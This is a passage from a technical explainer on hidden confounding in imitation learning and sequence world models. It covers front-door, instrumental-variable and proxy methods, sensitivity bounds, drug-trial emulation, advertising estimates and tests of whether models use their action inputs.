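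Once the second learner has settled on a wrong arm, it treats every pull as evidence for that arm, while the feedback is mostly evidence against it. The feedback outweighs the pulls only if its ratio of right to wrong signals exceeds the ratio by which the expert prefers the best arm to any other. In the earlier example, the feedback's ratio is three to one and the expert's is six to one, so the learner tends to keep pulling the wrong arm.

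Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive learners can recover from early mistakes if the hidden fact eventually becomes clear and mistakes aren't permanent. For learners that only study recordings, the guarantee allows errors to add up over the whole episode, and in some problems they do. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, giving the imitator the last five steps of history made it perform worse, but DAgger, an interactive method, showed no such decline.

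Vuorio and colleagues, however, prove that recordings alone can be enough if the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each one and the expert takes every action in every situation infinitely often. In the bandit, the expert tries each inferior arm 10% of the time, so the learner can estimate every arm's payout from a single long recording. It can then compare each recording's estimates with the results of its own actions to judge which recordings came from a game like its own, without needing to use its own choices as evidence. This method fails in the box game because the expert never opens the wrong box.

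Their practical method replaces this demanding assumption with exploration. The imitator acts in the environment without knowing the hidden fact, and a network learns to infer that fact from how the environment responds. The network then labels the expert's recordings, which the imitator learns from. Without consulting the expert, this method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third. It still requires access to the environment, and the hidden fact must stay fixed. Vuorio and colleagues mention that it might not stay fixed in driving, where conditions change from one stretch of road to the next.

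Another option is to assume that the causal graph is known. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that determines from the graph whether a learner can imitate a sequence of actions and, if so, what each action should depend on. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* applies the idea to a simulated robot in a maze. A hidden wind disturbs both the robot and its compass, so the compass readings correlate with the expert's turns. The graph shows that the compass affects nothing, so the method removes it from the input. The paper's two new algorithms averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, while imitators that ignored the graph almost always failed. However, the new algorithms also learn from their own attempts in the environment, and a wrong graph could make them discard a useful input.

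### Using a step between action and outcome

Sometimes the effect is identified even though the confounder stays hidden and nobody experiments. Pearl's front-door formula does this with a recorded variable m that lies between the action and the outcome:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(x′) · P(y | m, x′)

Suppose early braking works entirely by lowering the car's speed at a bend. Cars that brake early are slow there 75% of the time, and others 25% of the time, whatever the road surface. On ice, the risk of a skid is 20% for slow cars and 60% for fast ones. On other roads, it is 0.5% and 6.5%. These figures are consistent with the earlier table of 10,000 journeys, but now the log omits the ice:

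| Braking | Speed at the bend | Journeys | Skids | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Slow | 1,950 | 273 | 14.0% |
| Early | Fast | 650 | 283 | 43.5% |
| Not early | Slow | 1,850 | 19 | 1.0% |
| Not early | Fast | 5,550 | 441 | 7.9% |

The formula first finds the effect of speed. Braking is the only link between speed and the hidden ice, so adjusting for braking is enough. Drivers brake early on 26% of journeys, which gives

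P(skid | do(slow)) = 0.26 × 0.140 + 0.74 × 0.010 = 0.044

P(skid | do(fast)) = 0.26 × 0.435 + 0.74 × 0.079 = 0.172

It then combines this with the effect of braking on speed:

P(skid | do(brake)) = 0.75 × 0.044 + 0.25 × 0.172 = 0.076

P(skid | do(no brake)) = 0.25 × 0.044 + 0.75 × 0.172 = 0.140

Both answers are correct, even though the calculation never uses the road surface. An ordinary forced rollout on the same records still gives 21.4% for early braking, because the braking still acts as evidence of ice even when the speed is recorded. The same trained model can give the right answer if the user forces the braking, draws the speed, replaces the braking entry with one drawn at its natural frequency, and then draws the skid.

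The formula fails if braking affects skidding in some other way, for example by locking the wheels. It also fails if the same braking slows cars more on ice than elsewhere. Cases that avoid both problems are hard to find in ordinary driving.

### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose an alert sounds at random on half of all journeys and prompts a quarter of the drivers who would not have braked early to do so, whether or not the road is icy. Drivers brake early on 26% of journeys without the alert and 44.5% with it, and they skid on 10.16% and 9.52% respectively. Dividing the fall in skids by the rise in early braking shows that braking early reduces the risk of a skid by 3.5 percentage points for the drivers who do so because of the alert.

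If every driver braked early, the risk would be 6.4 points lower than if none did. The estimate from the alert is 3.5 points because it covers only the drivers the alert persuades to brake early, most of whom are on dry roads. To apply that estimate to everyone, an analyst must assume that early braking helps every driver equally. The calculation also assumes that the alert never makes anyone brake later.

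*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* gets its instrument from the recordings themselves. In its example, airline staff set profit margins, but ticket prices also vary with operating costs that the staff don't know and the data don't contain. If the cost disturbances are added to the intended price and are independent of those more than a few steps back, older history can serve as an instrument for the present situation. Longer-lasting disturbances require older history, which is a weaker instrument. The method removes the disturbance, but the resulting policy still uses past actions as clues to what the expert knew, so the method alone does not prevent self-delusion. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for whether a candidate instrument is valid.

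A proxy is a noisy measurement of the hidden confounder. If a thermometer correctly indicates ice or no ice 90% of the time, adjusting for its reading gives a 13.1% risk of skidding with early braking and 7.4% without. Early braking still appears harmful. A second thermometer can fix this if its errors are independent of the first one's and neither reading affects the braking or the skid. For each action, let h be an unknown number for each reading w of the second thermometer. The analyst chooses the two numbers so that, for each reading z of the first,

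P(skid | z, action) = Σ h(w) · P(w | z, action)

There are two equations and two unknowns. Averaging h over all journeys then gives the correct 7.6% with early braking. The method fails if the thermometers share errors or if the hidden cause has more relevant states than the readings can distinguish.

### Can many actions reveal a hidden cause?

Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed using the actions as proxies for hidden confounders. Their method, the deconfounder, fits a model in which one hidden variable explains why many actions occur together. It then estimates that variable for each case and adjusts for the estimate as if it were recorded data. The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one action.

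The idea is attractive for sequence models because they can infer a lot from a long list of actions. Suppose ten drivers take the same bend, each braking early with probability 0.9 if the road is icy and 0.1 otherwise. From how many of the other nine brake early, we can tell almost for certain whether the road is icy, so adjusting for that number gives nearly the right effect of braking for the tenth. With only one other driver, that driver's braking is no better a guide than the single thermometer, and the estimated effect is badly wrong.

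The records contain essentially no evidence of what would happen on a dry road if all ten were forced to brake, because they all brake early on a dry road only about once in 12.5 billion times. Alexander D'Amour raised this dilemma in 2019. If the actions do not determine the hidden cause, some confounding remains, but if they do, the data may lack the combinations needed to estimate the effect. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, rejected Wang and Blei's argument that the method controls for shared confounders and gave two simple cases where it doesn't.

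The method is also harder to apply to driving logs because drivers brake when they see brake lights ahead, so their actions can be correlated without any hidden cause. The critics do not rule out using other people's actions as indirect measurements of a hidden cause, but this requires assumptions about who reacts to what.

### How wrong could the answer be?

If none of these assumptions is credible, an analyst can still limit how much hidden confounding they consider plausible. For early braking, the earlier formula for the no-assumption bounds becomes

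P(skid | do(brake)) = 0.056 + 0.74 × q

where q is the risk that drivers who did not brake early would have faced if they had. The forced rollout sets q to 21.4%. Suppose the analyst assumes only that q lies between a tenth of that figure and the whole of it. The answer is then between 7.1% and 21.4%, which includes the true 7.6%. With no assumption at all, the range was 5.6% to 79.6%.

Analysts can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, give the threshold as R + √(R(R − 1)), where R is the ratio between the two observed risks. Here R is 3.4, so the threshold is 6.3. A hidden cause could account for the whole association if it were 6.3 times as common on journeys with early braking and multiplied the risk of a skid by 6.3. If either factor were smaller, the other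 would have to be larger. Ice exceeds the threshold on both counts, as it is 26 times as common on those journeys and raises the risk at least tenfold.

Neither calculation shows how strong the hidden cause really is. An analyst who has never thought of ice may consider 6.3 implausibly high.

### Rejecting a bad simulator

The no-assumption bounds can show that a simulator is wrong about an intervention, but not that it is right. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* uses them to build a statistical test for such errors that remains valid under any amount of hidden confounding.

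Manski's bounds are often too wide and can't be restricted to patients who respond in a particular way, so the paper derives bounds that can. Suppose a plan consists of two treatments, and doctors want to know the survival rate among patients whose cell count would fall after the first. In a made-up group of 1,000 patients, 900 get the first treatment. The count falls in 300 of them, of whom 270 get the second treatment and 189 survive.

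The method leaves out the 600 treated patients whose count did not fall. It keeps the 100 who never had the first treatment, because nobody knows how their count would have changed. Of the 400 patients who remain, 130 did not follow the full plan. Counting all 130 as deaths gives a lower bound on survival of 189/400, or 47%, and counting them all as survivors gives an upper bound of 319/400, or 80%. At the 5% level, the paper's type of test would require an allowance of six points for chance, and a simulator that gives 90% is outside the range even with that allowance.

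Focusing on a subgroup can therefore narrow the range. If only 60 of the other 600 patients also got the second treatment, the range for all 1,000 would be 67 percentage points wide, compared with 33 for the subgroup. The paper proves that its bounds are the best possible without more assumptions. It also proves that useful bounds generally do not exist for an exact value of a continuous measurement, so the doctors have to ask about a range of cell counts.

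The paper applies the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Accounting for how patients responded during treatment again made the bounds substantially more informative.

### Pre-training on simulated causal problems

A newer approach puts the assumptions into the training data. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) simulated millions of random causal systems. For each system, they generated a table of observational records, then forced a yes-or-no action and recorded the outcome. They trained a transformer to predict that outcome from the table, the forced action and the characteristics of a new case. Given a new table, the transformer can estimate the effect of an action without further training or a causal graph.

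Robertson and colleagues tested the model on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than ordinary regression and about as well as methods given the true graph. On one graph, where a hidden confounder left the effect unidentified, the model's predictions were widely spread, and the spread matched its errors.

This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. Suppose half the training systems follow the copying world, in which X determines Y, and half follow the hidden-coin world, in which it doesn't. The records look the same in both, so the best prediction for the probability that Y = 1 after forcing X = 1 is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. If the copying world made up 90% of the training systems, the best prediction from the same records would be 95%. The model is right on average over the simulated worlds,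 but its accuracy in the real one depends on how well the simulations represent it.

The evidence on that point is thin. Robertson and colleagues used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, but calculated the "true" effects from causal graphs that researchers generally accept, not from actual interventions. The model also handles only a single yes-or-no action and treats the rows of the table as independent, so it can't yet replace a forced rollout through a sequence of decisions.

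## How far off is the no-confounder approximation in practice?

Randomised actions, extra sensors and experts on call cost money, so engineers need to know how large an error these measures would prevent. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders could cause self-delusion in MotionLM, but report that in practice this does not "prevent strong performance on forecasting tasks". Ortega and colleagues also expect little harm when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

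Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that good forecasts are not enough. Their main example is a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change what other road users do and how much the car can see. Giving a model the action as an input is not enough to identify the effect of an action the driver did not choose. Ma and colleagues add that training to maximize likelihood gives little weight to rare events that may determine whether accelerating is acceptable, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. The paper is purely conceptual, so it does not estimate how large the errors are.

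The two positions are compatible, because MotionLM's scores measure forecasts of logged driving. A model of the 10,000 journeys that has no data on the road surface can forecast skids in its own records perfectly and still overstate the skid risk after forced early braking almost threefold. It is unclear how often real records lead to errors that large. Researchers in medicine and advertising have some evidence, because they can compare observational estimates with randomised experiments.

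### Repeating drug trials with insurance claims

Insurance claims record prescriptions, diagnoses and procedures, but not everything a doctor considered when choosing a drug. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, used three American claims databases to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. For each trial, they selected patients who had just started one of the two treatments and who met the trial's entry criteria, as far as the data allowed. They then matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment and compared their outcomes. Matching serves the same purpose as conditioning on the recorded history in a forced rollout.

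| Agreement with the randomised trial | All 32 trials | 16 closer imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

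A close imitation had a comparison treatment and outcome measure similar to the trial's, and the trial had no features that claims data cannot reproduce, such as starting the drug in hospital. Wang and Schneeweiss devised this classification after the fact, so the 0.93 is exploratory. The overall correlation is also fragile, ranging from 0.44 to 0.86 when one or two outlying trials were removed.

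The published estimates can be used to calculate the size of a typical error, which a correlation does not give. For 29 of the trials, both sources report the effect as a ratio, such as the rate of heart attacks on one drug divided by the rate on the other. The median gap between the database ratio and the trial ratio was 31% before matching and 13% after. Matching brought the estimate closer to the trial's in 21 cases and moved it further away in seven. These gaps include chance variation in both studies.

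| Trial | Randomised result | Database before matching | Database after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis drug) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes drug) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT (lung disease drug) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

A ratio below 1 favours the drug. HORIZON-PFT resembles the icy roads because the drug looks useless before matching and clearly helpful afterwards. In SAVOR-TIMI, matching removed only about half of the error. Claims data contain no placebo group, so the researchers compared the drug with a much cheaper class of established drugs. They expected patients' wealth to confound the comparison, because claims record it poorly. The same problem affected the database comparisons for two other diabetes trials. All three trials found almost no effect on heart disease, while the matched databases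 showed 10% to 19% fewer events.

Another likely source of IMPACT's error is that some patients had to stop their existing treatment when they joined the trial. Stopping could make them temporarily worse, and claims data could not reproduce this. "Starting the drug" therefore meant different things in the trial and in the records.

Wang and Schneeweiss designed the project as a best case, choosing trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders appeared in the claims data. But hindsight cannot explain all of the agreement, because they registered their protocols before analysing outcomes, and for two trials they had the database results before the trial results were public. In both cases, the database and trial results agreed on all three yes-or-no measures in the table.

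### Do the results hold more widely?

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including 29 from the claims project. The correlation between the observational and trial ratios was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. The observational ratios were 3% lower than the trial ratios on average, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The two ratios differed by less than 20% in 59% of the pairs.

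The review attributes disagreements mainly to differences in design rather than to a weakness of observational data itself, but its evidence for this is limited. Closer imitations agreed better with the trials, but the review's statistical model of the design differences explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Researchers who already know a trial's result may also be less likely to publish an imitation that disagrees with it. The review cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues, who examined 16 cases where ordinary observational studies appeared before the trials and found that those studies tended to overestimate treatment effects markedly.

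Some medical studies make a mistake similar to acausal conditioning. If researchers classify patients by a treatment they received later, everyone in the treated group must have survived long enough to receive it. The treatment then appears to prolong life even if it does nothing. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite a review that found it in 57% of observational studies. They also describe a Swedish study of when to start dialysis, in which an analysis that followed the time order of a trial agreed with the trial, while traditional analyses with time-related biases reversed the association.

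### Advertising, where the data are rich

Online platforms record far more about their users than insurers record about patients, but rich observations do not necessarily make confounding harmless. Platforms and advertisers also use what they know to choose who sees an advertisement and when. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) notes that firms often divide their budgets according to expected demand. Sales would then rise along with advertising even if the advertising had no effect. The paper quotes Gordon and co-authors' conclusion that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects".

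Suppose, for example, that 10% of users are already shopping for shoes. The platform shows a shoe advertisement to 80% of them and to 20% of everyone else. Without the advertisement, 10% of the shoppers and 0.5% of the others would buy. Seeing it raises each chance by a tenth, to 11% and 0.55%.

| How the analyst compares users | Purchase rate with the advertisement, relative to without |
|---|---|
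| True effect | 1.1 times |
| No adjustment | 5.0 times |
| Adjusting for a signal that identifies shoppers and non-shoppers correctly 90% of the time | 2.8 times |

Adjusting for the signal removes more than half of the error. The adjusted estimate is still useless for deciding whether to pay for the advertisement, because the true effect is small and the platform strongly selects which users see the ad.

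Checking such estimates requires experiments that platforms run on their own users, and outsiders can rarely see the results. Gordon and Zettelmeyer became part-time Facebook employees to use the data for *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a large-scale study of non-experimental ways to measure advertising. Moakler worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, and owned its stock.

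### How much of this applies to sequence models?

These comparisons show that adjusting for recorded history can remove much of the confounding and still leave an error that matters. They don't give a percentage that applies to a forced rollout, because the drug studies estimate the average effect of one choice between two treatments, and experts selected the comparison and the characteristics to match. A sequence model may have to predict the result of many choices in a row for one history, using whatever the log contains.

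Errors also matter more when effects are small. A 13% error is serious for a drug that reduces heart attacks by 15%. It matters much less when a planner predicts whether braking will stop a car sooner, because braking has a large effect that follows from physics. But when the planner predicts whether edging forward will make another driver yield slightly more often, modest confounding could reverse the answer.

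Fields also differ in how much the recorded history captures. Cameras and other sensors capture much of what a driver reacts to, though not a passenger's instructions or a glance from a pedestrian. In a written conversation, the main reason for the next sentence may be something only the writer knows. Good results on driving logs would therefore be weak evidence that the approximation holds for forced words in a chat.

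### Models that ignore the action

A forced rollout can also fail when nothing is hidden. Suppose the situation s completely determines the expert's action, so that a = π(s). The records then show only what happens when the expert's usual action follows each situation. If T(s, a) is the true next state, a model can fit the records perfectly with

prediction(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

This model receives the action a but ignores it. If every recorded driver brakes at a red light, the model can learn that cars stop at red lights and keep predicting a stop when a user forces the car to accelerate. A few exceptions in the records may not correct this, because the model would still be right almost every time if it ignored the action.

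*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on such expert behaviour. In one training task, Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When the agent is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it. In a new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. This takes only ordinary movement, which the models saw in training, but not from the positions and in the directions that Avoid-T requires.

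AnyGoal has eight such variants of four training tasks. Statistical checks confirmed that each position, angle and action in the new tasks was common enough in the training data on its own, but the combinations were rare. A planner used each trained model to search for actions that would reach the new goal, and the researchers counted how often it succeeded.

| Success rate | Push-T (training task) | Avoid-T (avoid the block) | Stack-T (place the block at a new angle) |
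|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, from images | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model, from images | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| DINO-WM, from images | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| Network given the exact positions | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% |

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether the models used their action input. They held the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much the models' internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less when the expert's goal strongly constrained the action, as one would expect if the models had partly learned to predict the expert.

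This cannot fully explain the failures. The network in the bottom row learned from the same expert behaviour and succeeded every time on Avoid-T, so the records contained enough information to learn ordinary movement. The new tasks also produced unfamiliar images, which the other models may have misread. But on Stack-T, even the network given exact positions did worse than in training. Its prediction error over 25 steps was 159 times as large as on Push-T, though the Push-T error was very small. Predicting contact between objects is harder than predicting free movement because an action's effect depends on exactly how the objects touch.

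Sensorimotor World Model differs from LeWorldModel mainly in being trained to predict which action connected two successive states, so its internal representation must retain the action's effects. This training may explain its success on Avoid-T, but it did not prevent the drop on Stack-T.

### Does the action matter to a driving forecast?

On real roads, a car's recent motion usually reveals what it will do in the next half second, so a model could forecast well without using the action. *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) tested this with models that predict camera frames up to 0.6 seconds ahead from four recent ones. Every pixel in these frames is labelled as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and the models predict the labels. The action is the car's speed and rate of turning.

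The researchers trained three versions of the same network: one without the action, one that received the action as an extra input, and one in which the action adjusted the signals inside every block. They then tested each version with the true future action and with an action from another drive. The score measures how well the predicted and actual areas overlap, averaged over object types, with 100 for a perfect match.

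| Model and dataset | Score with the true action | Change with another drive's action |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, no action | 57.0 | 0 |
| Cityscapes, action as an extra input | 59.1 | −14.8 |
| Cityscapes, action inside every block | 59.5 | −23.2 |
| BDD100K, no action | 45.0 | 0 |
| BDD100K, action as an extra input | 45.2 | −4.5 |
| BDD100K, action inside every block | 45.6 | −7.0 |

The models did use the action, although it added at most 2.5 points to their accuracy. A wrong action made the forecasts much worse than no action. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo checked their method in a simulation where the past often did not reveal the next action. A model trained on randomly shuffled actions learned to ignore them. When the researchers replaced the action, that model's score changed by no more than 0.02, while the models trained on the correct actions lost about 30 points.

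On Cityscapes, the two models that received the action differed by 0.3 points in accuracy, but one depended on the action 1.6 times as strongly as the other. In the simulation, they depended on it almost equally. When the history nearly determines the action, the records only partly determine how much a model uses the action, and the network's design also influences this. An engineer choosing between these models by their scores on logs would barely notice the difference in how much they depend on the action.

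A model can depend on the action and still respond to it incorrectly. Some replacement actions were implausible, such as a high speed just after standing still, so part of the drop may come from confusing the model. Setting the turning rate to zero or using the average action stayed within the normal range, and still lowered the score by 7 to 17 points on Cityscapes. The test also mostly measures how the car's own motion changes its view, over a period too short for other drivers to react much, so it provides little evidence about whether they would yield.

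### Checks a user can run

Before forcing an action, a user can list what the recorded actor knew that the data omit. For a driver, this might include a siren, a planned exit or eye contact with a cyclist. For a doctor, it might include how frail the patient looked. An item on the list matters only if it influenced both the action and the outcome. For each one that did, the user can note which way omitting it would push the estimate. For example, an expensive drug may look better than it is because the patients who take it are wealthier. If an important confounder is missing from the data, the user needs either one of the remedies for hidden confounders or a range of answers instead of a single rollout.

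The next step is to test action support. The probability a sequence model gives each action before the user forces it is a rough measure of this support. Over a long plan, these probabilities multiply, so the records may contain few or no complete examples. The plan may still be predictable if each step depends on only a few familiar conditions, but the user should then check that the data contain each action together with those conditions. AnyGoal shows that finding each action and each situation separately in the data is not enough.

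A user can also swap the forced action and see whether the prediction changes. A model trained on shuffled actions provides a baseline, since its predictions should not depend on the action. Checking something the action cannot affect is equally useful. If forcing the rear car forward makes the predicted lead car move in the same instant, the model has a leak or a missing common cause. Wang and Schneeweiss ran a similar check with 35 control outcomes whose results they could predict from earlier research, such as no difference in pneumonia between two heart drugs. They reported the expected result for 83% of these. The main outcome can still be confounded when a control gives the expected result. A failed control does not prove confounding either, since the main result still agreed strongly with the trial in five of the six failures.

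Finally, the user can compare a few forced rollouts with real trials, recording the model's predictions beforehand and choosing actions at random where that is safe. Each trial has to use the same action, starting situations and time period as its rollout, or a disagreement will be as hard to interpret as IMPACT's. The trials should include actions people rarely choose and situations where the list of omissions gives the most reason to doubt the model.

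A small trial can expose a large error. In the braking example, the model that omits the road surface predicts about 21 skids in 100 journeys with forced early braking, while a randomised test on a track with the same mix of conditions would produce about 8. Detecting an error of 13%, the median in the matched drug studies, would take about 6,000 journeys, because the test would have to distinguish a true risk of 7.6% from a predicted 8.6%.
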